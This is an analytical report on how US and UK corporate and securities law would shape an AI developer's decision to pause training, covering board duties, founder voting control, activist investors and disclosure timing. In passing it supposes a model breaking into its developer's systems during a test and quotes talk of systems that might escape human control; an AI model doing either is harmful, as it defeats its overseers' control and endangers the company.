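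Alphabet's directors have already settled one oversight suit. According to Alphabet's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action*, shareholders accused them of failing to oversee anticompetitive practices in search, advertising and mobile software. In the 2025 settlement, Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years, and it set up a separate risk and compliance committee. The spending averages $50 million a year, compared with Alphabet's capital spending of $91.4 billion in 2025. The suit may have changed which directors hear about legal risks, but the cost is far too small to change how Alphabet builds AI.

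The duty might not force a board to pause. Courts usually consider these claims only after a disaster, when a pause would come too late. An ignored warning also supports a claim only if it is evidence of misconduct. Food and aircraft safety are heavily regulated, but a developer whose model fails the company's voluntary test may not have broken any law. The claim would be stronger if a statute required the test or if the model had already harmed people, so the duty probably applies more to releasing a model than to training one.

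The biggest limit is that directors have to consider a warning but do not have to agree with it. If Alphabet's board studied the failed test, asked for a second opinion and decided in good faith to keep training, it would have the same protection as a board that halted. Only a board that knowingly ignored the warning would risk liability. Chancellor William Allen, who decided *Caremark*, called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, and Delaware judges still quote him. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) describe *Boeing* as one of a series of decisions in which such claims survived an early motion to dismiss, but no director was found liable in either *Marchand* or *Boeing*.

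A careful board that halts a run faces almost no threat of a lawsuit. The threat is slightly greater, though still small, for a board that ignores a failed test, because the charter cannot protect it and an accident would give the plaintiffs a sympathetic case. A director who thought only about lawsuits would therefore lean towards stopping, or at least towards asking for more information.

### Delaware's new rules, Washington and Texas

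In March 2025, Delaware enacted SB 21, which created "safe harbors" for deals between a company and a controlling shareholder. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) explains that directors and controllers avoid both damages and court orders if the deal gets the required approval. Depending on the deal, that approval must come from an informed committee of disinterested directors, the disinterested minority shareholders, or both. Opponents argued that the act unconstitutionally took power from the Court of Chancery and eliminated existing claims. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway*, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*.

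The safe harbors would matter little to an ordinary halt, which is not a deal with anyone. They could matter if the company rented chips idled by the halt to another business owned by its controlling shareholder. SB 21 affects the hypothetical suit more directly by limiting shareholders' requests for company records. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026) describes this change as a curb on "vexatious" demands. Shareholders now get mainly formal documents such as minutes and board papers. The plaintiffs in *Boeing* relied heavily on directors' emails, which would be harder to obtain today. Oversight claims are therefore harder to bring, and the minutes are even more important to a board that halts.

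Microsoft is a Washington corporation, but a suit over a halt at the company would probably go much as it would in Delaware. Washington's courts have their own business judgment rule, and in 2009 the state's supreme court adopted Delaware's approach to when a shareholder may sue on the company's behalf without first demanding that the board act. Washington also lets companies free directors from damages for carelessness, though not for intentional misconduct or knowingly breaking the law.

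SpaceX's shareholders would find it much harder to sue, because the company moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas requires a written demand on the board before any derivative suit, so shareholders cannot skip this step by arguing that a demand would be futile. Since 2025 a Texas statute has also given directors of listed companies the business judgment presumption. To overcome it, a shareholder has to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. The same reform lets a listed company block derivative suits by anyone who holds less than a set percentage of its shares, up to 3%. Judging by the size of SpaceX's June offering, a 3% stake would be worth well over $2 billion. If SpaceX set the threshold at 3%, almost no individual investor could bring a derivative suit, whether over a board decision to halt xAI's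 training or a refusal to halt it.

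## Who holds the votes at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

Shareholders who have little chance in court can still try to outvote the people running the company. This could work at Microsoft, because each share has one vote and nobody holds a large block. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the founders hold most of the votes, so they could keep or refuse a pause even if every other shareholder disagreed.

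### How a small stake becomes a majority

A company can issue several classes of shares that have the same claim on its profits but different numbers of votes. Typically the public buys Class A shares with one vote each, and the founders keep Class B shares with ten. A Class B share usually turns into a Class A share when its owner sells it, so outsiders can't buy the extra votes.

Mark Zuckerberg has 60.8% of the votes at Meta with 13.5% of the shares. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 2,196 million Class A shares, with one vote each, and 342.4 million Class B shares, with ten votes each, for a total of 5,620 million votes. Zuckerberg has 341.8 million of the Class B shares, which carry 3,418 million votes.

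A founder who holds all the ten-vote shares, which make up a fraction *f* of the company, has 10*f* / (1 + 9*f*) of the votes. That is a majority when *f* is more than one eleventh, or about 9.1%. Zuckerberg could therefore sell almost a third of his shares and still outvote everyone else combined. In practice his margin is larger, because some shareholders don't vote. The turnout Meta (2026) reported for its annual meeting in May implies that he had about 66% of the votes present.

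Alphabet also has Class C shares, which carry no votes. Larry Page holds 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, almost entirely through Class B shares. Their Class B shares together make up only 6.2% of the company, counting the 5,438 million Class C shares in Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026). Brin also held about 360 million Class C shares in February, according to Alphabet's *Director's Dealing 2026* (2026). He could sell them all without losing any votes, though his financial stake would fall from about 6% to 3%. Alphabet also pays its staff in Class C shares, which does not weaken the founders' control.

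Elon Musk has far more of his own money at stake. He owns about 45% of SpaceX, according to *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended registration document for its IPO, put his share of the votes at 82.3% if the underwriters bought all the extra shares available to them, which they did (SpaceX, 2026).

| Company | Votes per share | Largest holders | Their share of the votes |
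|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 1, 10 or none | Page and Brin | 52.7% |
| Meta | 1 or 10 | Zuckerberg | 60.8% |
| SpaceX | 1 or 10 | Musk | 82.3% |
| Microsoft | 1 | Large fund managers | No controlling holder |

(Anthropic also has unequal votes.)

### What the other shareholders can force

Meta's other shareholders cannot win any ordinary vote that Zuckerberg opposes. NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan has repeatedly asked Meta to move to one vote per share. The proposal failed in 2025, although the plan says 88% of outside shareholders supported it. When it returned in 2026, Meta replied that the existing structure lets its leaders "focus on the long term". Eleven of the twelve directors Meta nominated that year counted as independent, but each needs Zuckerberg's votes to keep the seat.

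Alphabet differs in that neither founder has a majority alone. Page and Brin have one together, so the other shareholders can't win as long as the two agree. A proposal for equal votes got about 31% in June 2026, and could not have passed even if everyone else had supported it. But if Page wanted a new board that would end a training halt and Brin wanted to keep the existing one, whoever won over roughly half of the remaining votes would prevail. Fund managers such as BlackRock, which had 2.5% of the votes in its last report, would then matter much more.

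SpaceX gives outsiders the least power. Its Class B shareholders elect 51% of the board as a separate group, and only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of fund overseers had objected to this before the IPO, pointing out that Musk could lose his job only by voting against himself. SpaceX also told investors that it would use its controlled-company status to avoid some Nasdaq rules, and that it did not expect the committee handling executive pay and board nominations to consist entirely of independent directors.

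Getting a proposal onto SpaceX's ballot is close to impossible. Its bylaws require the proposer to hold 3% of the voting shares for at least six months, a stake SpaceX valued at about $53 billion at the IPO price. The proposer must also solicit shareholders with at least 67% of the votes. All other shareholders together have less than 18%, so any campaign to make SpaceX pause, or to end a pause, would have to ask Musk for his support. SpaceX set the same 3% threshold for derivative suits.

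Every Microsoft director stands for election each year, so shareholders can replace the entire board at one annual meeting. They can't order the company to resume a training run, but they can elect directors who would do so.

### A shield and a veto

Founder control could protect a pause from the investors most likely to end it. If Zuckerberg halted training and Meta's shares fell by half, no fund could dismiss him or elect directors who would overrule him, and no buyer could take over the company without his agreement. In the letter they published before Google's IPO, Page and Brin similarly argued that their control would let the company ignore short-term pressure.

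Founders who control the votes still have reasons to care about the share price. Each $100 fall in Meta's share price would cost Zuckerberg about $34 billion on paper. He has also pledged 12 million shares, only about 3.5% of his holding, as security for debt, and a lender might ask for more collateral if those shares lost much of their value. Employees' shares would lose value too. A founder with voting control can accept these losses, but a chief executive without it might lose the job first.

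A founder can also use the same votes to refuse a pause. Meta's other shareholders own 86.5% of the company but have only 39% of the votes, so Zuckerberg could continue training even if all of them wanted to halt it. Founder control could therefore help or hurt the chance of a pause, depending heavily on what the four founders think.

Their public statements mostly favor racing to develop AI. In April 2026 Zuckerberg said in the quarterly results of Meta (2026) that the company was "on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people". The previous September he had said misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but being too slow was the greater risk. According to NorthStar, Meta lost $214 billion in market value in October 2025 because its AI spending alarmed investors, but Zuckerberg kept spending. His control has so far protected Meta's AI program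 from shareholders who wanted to scale it back.

Brin told Google's AI staff in a February 2025 memo, which *The New York Times* obtained, that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across nearly all kinds of thinking.) He urged them to work about 60 hours a week and complained that Google's products had too many filters. Page has said much less in public. Musk has claimed that Page once called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds, but this is Musk's side of a private argument.

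Musk has argued both for slowing AI development and for racing ahead with it. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He incorporated xAI the same month. By 2025 he was saying that AI would arrive with or without him and that he would rather take part than watch.

Elon Musk's views on who should control AI have changed too. Semafor recalls his complaint that he had too little say at Tesla. In January 2024 he said he wanted about 25% of Tesla's votes before he would build it into a leader in AI. That share would give him influence while still letting other shareholders overrule him, which SpaceX's other shareholders cannot do.

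These remarks are only weak evidence of what any of the four would do after a frightening test result. Musk's 2023 position suggests he might support an industry-wide pause. But a founder who believes a less careful rival would take the lead if his company alone slowed down has a reason to refuse a training halt, even if he takes the danger seriously. Based on what the four have said so far, they seem more likely to use their control to block a training halt than to protect one.

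### Microsoft and the activists

Microsoft has made the plainest promise of the listed companies to stop developing a model it can't make safe, but no founder holds enough votes to protect that promise. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft would not keep developing a system that might escape human control. If Microsoft stopped development for this reason and its shares stayed low, an activist investor could try to reverse the decision.

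An activist fund usually starts by privately asking the board to change whatever is keeping the share price low. If the board refuses, the fund publishes its case, nominates its own candidates and asks the big fund managers for their votes, because it can rarely afford many shares. Boards often settle before the vote by offering the fund a seat.

ValueAct Capital went through most of these steps at Microsoft in 2013. In April the fund revealed a stake of about $2 billion, less than 1% of the company. Steve Ballmer had been chief executive since 2000, and investors had grown frustrated that the share price had barely moved for a decade. In August Ballmer announced that he would retire within a year. A week later, Microsoft avoided a contested election by agreeing to let ValueAct's president, Mason Morfit, join the board. Morfit took his seat in March 2014, shortly after Satya Nadella became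 chief executive.

It is unclear how much of this ValueAct caused. Ballmer said that leaving was his own decision, and Microsoft's directors had already been pressing him to change the company faster. But the fund got a seat on the board with a tiny stake and without a shareholder vote. A similar stake would cost much more today, about $8 billion for every $1 trillion of Microsoft's market value, but an activist doesn't need one that large. In 2021 a small fund called Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with about 0.02% of the shares, because large fund managers backed it.

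Engine No. 1 wanted ExxonMobil to prepare for a world that burned less oil. A fund could use the same method to make Microsoft more cautious about AI, if it could persuade index funds that an AI accident would damage the rest of their holdings. An activist fund that wanted to end a pause in AI development would have a case that was easier to explain, since it could point to the fall in the share price and a rival's new model.

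The price fall could also attract a bid for the whole company. Suppose Microsoft's shares drop from $100 to $70 after a training halt. A buyer offers $90, which existing shareholders may welcome after months at $70. If restarting training brings the value back to $100, the buyer gains $10 a share. The bid makes sense only if the buyer can reverse the cause of the fall. If governments ordered an industry-wide pause, a new owner would have to comply too. Restarting would also do little to help if investors had sold because they now expected an accident.

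A bid for Microsoft would still be very difficult. Almost any buyer would have to pay mainly in its own shares and persuade competition authorities to allow the deal. In December 2026 Tesla and SpaceX abandoned talks on a $3.5 trillion combination, which would have been the largest merger in history. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the committees negotiating for the two companies could not agree on what each was worth, even though Musk led both. Microsoft's board could also adopt a poison pill to stop a buyer from accumulating shares, although the buyer could respond by running board candidates who promised to remove it. A much more realistic threat is an activist who demands a new chief executive or a sale of the AI business.

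### A lab inside another company

Google DeepMind grew out of a British company that Google bought in 2014, and xAI was a separate company before SpaceX acquired it. Subsidiaries like these can have their own directors, but those directors have little power to maintain a pause if the parent company decides to end it.

The standard US case is *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988). Shortly before Panhandle, a pipeline company, distributed the shares of its wholly owned subsidiary Anadarko to its own shareholders, it had Anadarko's board approve changes to gas contracts that favored Panhandle. Anadarko sued once it was independent. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for Panhandle, holding that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders.

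British law leads to a similar result. Under the Companies Act 2006, directors owe their duties to the company and must use independent judgment. They must act in the way they think most likely to make the company succeed for the benefit of its shareholders, while considering long-term consequences and the effect on the community. DeepMind's directors could use those considerations to defend a training halt. But Alphabet, DeepMind's sole ultimate owner, controls all the votes and can replace the directors by a simple majority.

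The Act does let a company adopt purposes other than benefiting its members, and directors must then pursue them. This would not protect a subsidiary for long, because an owner with all the votes can rewrite the subsidiary's constitution. Such a purpose can also easily disappear without a change of owner. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but gave up that status in 2024, according to CNBC, well before SpaceX bought it.

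When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, they got Google to promise that the military would not use DeepMind's technology and to agree to create an ethics board. Hal Hodson reported in *1843* magazine in 2019 that a separate agreement was meant to give that board control over any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that the board met only once, at SpaceX in 2015. Musk attended the meeting, and he helped found OpenAI a few months later.

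The founders then spent years negotiating for a new legal structure. Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that they had wanted one like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had told staff the previous month that the talks were over. Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024) adds that the founders had planned a "global interest company" that would put its public mission ahead of profit, and that they told employees about the plan years before it collapsed.

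An independent DeepMind would have had the legal right to continue a training halt after Alphabet's directors wanted it to end, but it might not have been able to afford one for long. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and it depended on Google for money and computing power. Google could have declined to renew that funding, or trained a competing model with its own researchers. DeepMind's leaders would have had no right to stop Google's work.

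DeepMind instead became more closely tied to its owner. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and assigned the combined group to build Gemini. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, in a post Hassabis co-wrote. When asked at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country also stopped. He can recommend such a pause to Alphabet's board, but Page and Brin have the votes to replace any director who agrees with him.

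## When securities law requires a pause to be disclosed

Shareholders need to know about a pause before they can sue over it, vote on it or sell because of it. A listed company can often wait weeks to disclose one, because US law does not require it to reveal every fact that would interest investors. It must disclose a pause when a specific rule requires it, or when silence would make an earlier statement misleading. Both duties cover only material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to buy, sell or vote.

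### What triggers disclosure

Item 303, a rule of the federal stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires managers of listed US companies to discuss in their annual and quarterly reports any "known trends or uncertainties" that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. A training halt that delays a flagship model's revenue until the following year fits that description. The annual report must also list the main risks to the business, and each quarterly report must mention any material change to the list.

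Between these reports, a company must file a Form 8-K when an event on a fixed list happens, usually within four business days. A pause is not itself on the list. The closest items are material exit costs, such as the cost of ending leases or laying off staff, and a material impairment, a write-down of an asset that has lost value. A program halt would probably trigger both, because the company would have data centers and employees it no longer needed. A release delay or a short training halt would usually trigger neither. The chips would still be useful, and companies generally deduct training costs from profit as research spending when they incur them, so there would be little to write down. If a model broke into the company's own systems during a test, a separate item on material cybersecurity incidents might apply.

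Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure", stops companies from telling favored investors first. If a finance chief deliberately tells a fund manager that a model will be late, the company must tell the public at the same time. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company has 24 hours or until the next day's trading starts, whichever is later, to tell the public. The rule covers disclosures to investors and market professionals, so a company may still discuss a failed test with a government institute, or with an outside evaluator who has agreed to keep it confidential. The law firm WilmerHale (2026) says Form 8-K and Regulation FD would still apply under an SEC proposal to let companies report every six months.

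### How likely and how large

A failed test may or may not lead to a delay, so a company has to decide whether a possible delay is material. The standard answer comes from the Supreme Court's *Basic v Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, then agreed to a merger at $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued. The court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would affect the company, and that judges must weigh both case by case.

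Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $50 billion and told investors in January 2027 that it expected to release its flagship model in June. If the model slips by two quarters, the developer loses $5 billion of revenue, made up of $2 billion in each quarter and $1 billion from customers who switch to a rival. The table multiplies that loss by the chance of a slip at three moments, and compares the result with the developer's revenue and that of a listed parent eight times its size.

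| Moment | Chance of a two-quarter slip | Expected loss | Share of the developer's $50 billion revenue | Share of a parent's $400 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failed safety test | 20% | $1 billion | 2% | 0.25% |
| Failed retest | 60% | $3 billion | 6% | 0.75% |
| Board orders a halt | 100% | $5 billion | 10% | 1.25% |

The law sets no numerical cut-off for materiality. Accountants often start from 5% when they judge errors in a company's accounts, though SEC staff warned in 1999 against relying on that figure alone. Under a 5% threshold, the developer's problem becomes material at the retest, while the parent's never does. The same halt could therefore be material for Anthropic but too small for Alphabet to mention.

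However, one year's revenue may be the wrong measure of magnitude, because investors in AI developers are mostly paying for profits they expect much later. If the developer is worth $1 trillion and the slip would cut that by 15%, a 20% chance of the slip is an expected loss of $30 billion. A cautious lawyer would therefore treat the first failed test as material, at least when deciding who may trade.

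### Silence and half-truths

Most investors who sue over misleading information use SEC Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud. They must prove that the company misstated or left out something material, that it did so knowingly or with extreme recklessness, and that they lost money as a result. The rule prohibits leaving out a fact only if the omission makes the company's own statements misleading.

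The Supreme Court unanimously applied that limit to Item 303 in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil that was about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped the sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5% from 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public documents. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had violated Item 303 and that this alone amounted to fraud.

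The Supreme Court disagreed, because Rule 10b-5 covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a half-truth to a child who ate a whole cake telling his parents he had dessert, and a pure omission to the child telling them nothing. If a developer's model fails a safety test and the company wrongly leaves this out of its quarterly report, investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5 for the silence alone. They can sue if the report says the model is in final testing and leaves out the failure. The SEC can act in either case, since it enforces Item 303 itself.

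Langevoort, a scholar of securities law, criticizes the foundations of this rule (2025). The court took it from a footnote in *Basic* that was not needed to decide that case. The footnote was based on an insider-trading case, where the buyer and seller never speak to each other and silence raises different problems.

A company can also mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Ikuta (2021) set out this rule in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California and Washington. In March 2018, Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users over three years. Its records of who had viewed the data went back only two weeks. A staff memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators and almost guarantee that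 Pichai, who then ran Google, would have to testify before Congress. According to the complaint, he and Page decided to close the consumer version of Google+ and keep the problem secret.

Alphabet told investors in its next two quarterly reports that there had been "no material changes" to its risk factors, which included the possibility of a security failure. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug in October, and Alphabet's shares fell by about $76 over three days. Rhode Island sued on behalf of its state pension fund.

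Ikuta let the claims over the quarterly reports go ahead. Alphabet objected that it had fixed the bug before filing the reports and that no user had been harmed. She replied that Alphabet's business depended on trust, and that fixing one bug did not remove the doubts about its security. She threw out the claims over ten other statements, including Pichai's remark that Google had a "very robust and strong privacy program", mostly because they were too vague to mislead anyone. Alphabet settled the case in 2024 for $350 million.

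The Ninth Circuit applied the same rule to Facebook in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it without deciding the question. At least one other appeals court has been more lenient, but Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic are all based in the Ninth Circuit. Morrison Foerster's *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures* advises companies to stop writing "no material changes" once a risk they listed has occurred.

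A developer that warns investors its models "may" fail safety tests has to reconsider that wording once a model has failed one. Fixing the fault would not necessarily help if the failure showed that the company's controls were weak. Executives would also struggle to claim ignorance. Directors protect themselves against oversight suits by making sure that failed tests are reported to the board, and the records of those reports also prove to investors that the people who signed the quarterly report had heard about the failure.

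### From a failed test to the earnings call

The timeline below follows the $50 billion developer from its failed test to its next quarterly report, assuming the company withholds the news for as long as the law allows.

| Date in 2027 | Event | What the company may say | What it must say | Who may not trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The model fails a safety test partway through training | "No comment" | Nothing yet | Staff and executives who know, if the result is material |
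| 10 March | The model fails a retest, and the finance chief speaks at a bank's conference | That the company does not discuss unreleased models | The truth about the delay, if the finance chief discusses the June date | Everyone who knows, and the company itself |
| 16 March | The board halts training | That it has halted training and why | Nothing yet | The same people, and anyone they tip off |
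| 22 March | Deadline for a Form 8-K | More than the form requires | Any material exit costs or write-down that the board approved on 16 March | The same people |
| 22 April | Earnings call | A new release date, with warnings | Enough about the halt to keep its forecasts from misleading | The same people |
| 23 April | Quarterly report | Its reasons for the halt | The likely effect on revenue, if material, and any material change in its risks | Insiders, until investors have had a day or two to absorb the news |

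The company's greatest legal risk comes at the conference on 10 March. If the finance chief says the model is on track for June, investors who buy that afternoon have a strong claim. Refusing to comment is much safer, because the Supreme Court said in *Basic* that "no comment" generally counts as silence. This only works if the company refuses routinely, because an executive who discusses every model except the one in trouble reveals the problem. Courts disagree about whether the company must also withdraw its January forecast, which was honest when it was made.

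The trading ban covers buying as well as selling, so the company has to suspend any purchases of its own shares. Executives can keep selling under a plan they adopted before they knew about the pause, but they must wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and the first sale. The ban may also extend to rivals' shares. In 2024, a jury agreed with the SEC that an employee broke the law by using secret news about his own company to trade in a similar one.

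These restrictions make secrecy harder. If the company suddenly banned the whole training team from trading, hundreds of people would know that something had happened. The company also can't safely sell new shares to the public while hiding a material halt, so a developer that needs outside money may have to choose between raising it and keeping the halt secret.

### Forecasts and the safe harbor

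Congress created a safe harbor in 1995 so that investors could not sue every time a forecast turned out wrong. It protects a company against private suits over a forward-looking statement if the company identified the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The SEC can still bring its own case.

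The protection for forecasts helped Tesla in 2021, when the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over its plan to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. Tesla had missed the target badly, but the target was a forecast. Comparing the case with Alphabet's, Ikuta also noted that Tesla's warnings had acknowledged that it was already having the kind of difficulties they described.

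"We expect to release the model in September" is also a forecast, but "The model has passed our safety tests" is a statement of fact, so the safe harbor does not cover it. A warning that the model might fail a test is unlikely to count as meaningful if the model has already failed one. The company's safest course is to disclose the new date and the failed test together, which is also the most useful thing it could tell investors.

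The SEC may widen these protections. Corso reported in *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* (2026) that the agency's chairman, Paul Atkins, had suggested shielding companies from litigation when they do not report how a highly publicized event affects their business. This might cover an industry-wide pause ordered by a government, since investors would have heard of it, but it would not protect a company that hid a failed test.

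### Lawsuits over AI promises

Suits of this kind are becoming more common, and in February Skadden (2026) described a "surge" in AI-related securities claims. Most have gone badly for investors so far. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) found that companies had at least partly won all nine rulings on motions to dismiss in AI-related class actions filed between January 2023 and June 2025. Many of the suits accuse a company of exaggerating its use of AI. For example, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* describes a complaint that Innodata had rebranded itself as an AI company without changing its business. A judge dismissed the complaint but allowed the investors to try again.

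The shareholder suit against Apple over Siri, its voice assistant, is the closest to a suit over a delayed AI model. In June 2024 Apple previewed a version of Siri that would draw on a user's personal information and understand what was on the screen. It promoted these features with the iPhone 16, then postponed them in March 2025. Shareholders accuse Apple of overstating what Siri could do. Apple replied that the shareholders had no proof its executives knew in June 2024 that the features would be significantly late, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026). In February 2026 Apple asked the judge to dismiss the case, and both sides have finished their written arguments, according to Kessler Topaz, a law firm for the shareholders.

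Apple's customers have done better than its shareholders. Miller (2026), in *Apple Siri settlement*, reported that a judge had approved a $250 million settlement, worth up to $95 per device, of a consumer suit over the same delay. The customers said they had bought phones for features that did not arrive. A developer that sells subscriptions by promising a coming model could face similar claims if it then held the model back.

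Investors have also sued over claims about safety. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit accusing Tesla of overstating how safe and capable its self-driving software was. Shareholders brought a similar suit in Texas in August 2025, after Tesla's first robotaxis made driving errors in public.

These investors all object to what a company said, and none argues that it should have released an unfinished product. A developer that never announces release dates therefore has little to fear from such investors when it delays a model. If it has promised a date, a safety reason for the delay gives it no special protection, though explaining that reason honestly makes fraud harder to prove.

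### Stricter rules for IPO documents

A company has to be more careful in the documents for its IPO. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable for a material error in its registration statement, even if the error was innocent. Investors usually don't have to show that they read the document. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by proving that they investigated properly, but the company cannot. Section 11 also covers leaving out a required fact, and the Supreme Court relied on this difference in *Macquarie* when it read Rule 10b-5 more narrowly. The safe harbor for forecasts doesn't apply to an IPO.

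Damages are measured from the price an investor paid, up to the $83 at which Anthropic sold the shares, so someone who bought a share for $111.50 on the first day of trading and still held it at $60 could claim at most $23. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares, so claims could reach $22.5 billion if all current holders could sue. Anthropic would owe less if it could prove that part of the fall in the share price had other causes. Investors must also show that their shares came from the offering, which becomes difficult once employees and early backers start selling theirs on the same exchange.

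Courts judge a registration statement by the facts on the day it takes effect, so a later decision to pause does not make it false. The timing could still have caused trouble for Anthropic, which announced its pause soon after listing. If its shares had dropped, investors would have asked whether it had decided on the pause before the IPO. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares instead rose about 7% when the market opened. That left investors little reason to sue. *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company had also told investors about an earlier training delay as something that had already happened.

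### How disclosure helps and hurts a pause

A listed developer can keep a short pause secret more easily than a long one. A six-week training halt could begin and end between two quarterly reports, and if it barely affected revenue, the company might never have to mention it. At least one report would come out during a six-month halt, and rivals read those reports too. Once they know a competitor has stopped, they can bring forward a release or approach its customers, so an executive who expects this has a reason not to pause.

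Anthropic's pause gave rivals a good deal of information, including roughly how much time they have. Besides holding back releases, the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Nolan adds that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

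A public announcement also makes a pause harder to fake. If a listed company said it had stopped training while secretly continuing, it would be making a false statement of fact to investors. Amodei's statement that no particular safety incident had prompted the delay is just as specific. This gives rivals some reason to believe such an announcement, which would help if several developers were trying to pause together. Private investors would have to show a loss to sue, and they might be pleased to learn that their company had kept training, but the SEC would not need to show that anyone had lost money.

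If Microsoft told investors that it was following its published safety framework while it continued to develop a model whose risks it knew it could not mitigate, the statement would be false, and a court could test it. If Microsoft said only that it was committed to responsible AI, a court would probably dismiss the claim as too vague, as Ikuta did with Google's praise of its own privacy program. Lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer weaker promises. Meta's current, softer wording would be easier to defend than its old commitment to stop. The largest developers can't avoid the problem by publishing nothing, because a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires them to publish a framework and prohibits materially misleading statements about whether they are following it.

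## How quarterly earnings bear on a delay

Even a release delay too small to trigger any disclosure rule can leave a company's quarterly revenue below what investors expected. Executives try to avoid such shortfalls, and several studies suggest that they give up long-term value to do so. This pressure discourages release delays, but it may encourage a halt in training, which can increase a quarter's reported profit.

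### Forecasts, guidance and the call

Analysts at banks and research firms forecast each large company's revenue and earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares). The average of their forecasts is called the consensus. Many companies influence it by publishing guidance, their own forecast for the next quarter or year. Alphabet has long declined to forecast its revenue, whereas Meta gives a range for the coming quarter and Microsoft gives one for each of its divisions. When a company reports its results, traders compare them with the consensus within seconds, and executives then answer analysts' questions on a conference call.

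A small earnings miss can reduce the share price by far more than the missing profit is worth. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) examines why, using a survey of senior finance executives at 401 companies and interviews with 20 finance chiefs. The finance chiefs said that a well-run company can almost always find a few extra cents a share by trimming spending or postponing a project. A company that still falls short therefore looks as if it has no such options left. One finance chief compared a miss to seeing one cockroach and assuming there are hundreds behind the walls. If the company had given guidance, the miss also suggests that its managers cannot predict their own business.

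After a company misses its earnings target, executives have to use the earnings call to explain what went wrong, rather than describe their plans as they can after a good quarter. Analysts also begin to doubt the next forecast. Some executives fear for their careers, and one told Graham and colleagues, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job."

Investors are more forgiving if the company can confirm its full-year forecast, or if measures other than profit still look healthy. A developer that delays a model by 90 days and names a new date might manage both by pointing to heavy use of its older models and arguing that it will recover most of the delayed revenue by December. A developer that stops until it is satisfied with its safeguards can't name a date, so it can't honestly confirm its annual forecast. Anthropic is in this position, since it may extend its pause in January. A long delay with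 a known end may be easier to defend on an earnings call than a shorter one with no end date.

### A 90-day delay in the accounts

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before approving a launch, boards should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay. The finance chief would work out which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and how the delay would affect cash, guidance and pay.

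The figures below are hypothetical and use the same $50 billion developer and the listed parent eight times its size. Each planned to release the same model at the start of the quarter and bring in $2 billion from it by the end. A company that delays the release saves the $0.5 billion it would have spent serving the model's customers, but it still pays all its other costs, including salaries and the chips it has already reserved.

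| | Developer, forecast | Developer, with delay | Parent, forecast | Parent, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $12.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $100 billion | $98 billion |
| Costs | $11.5 billion | $11 billion | $70 billion | $69.5 billion |
| Profit | $1 billion | Loss of $0.5 billion | $30 billion | $28.5 billion |
| Shortfall in revenue | | 16% | | 2% |

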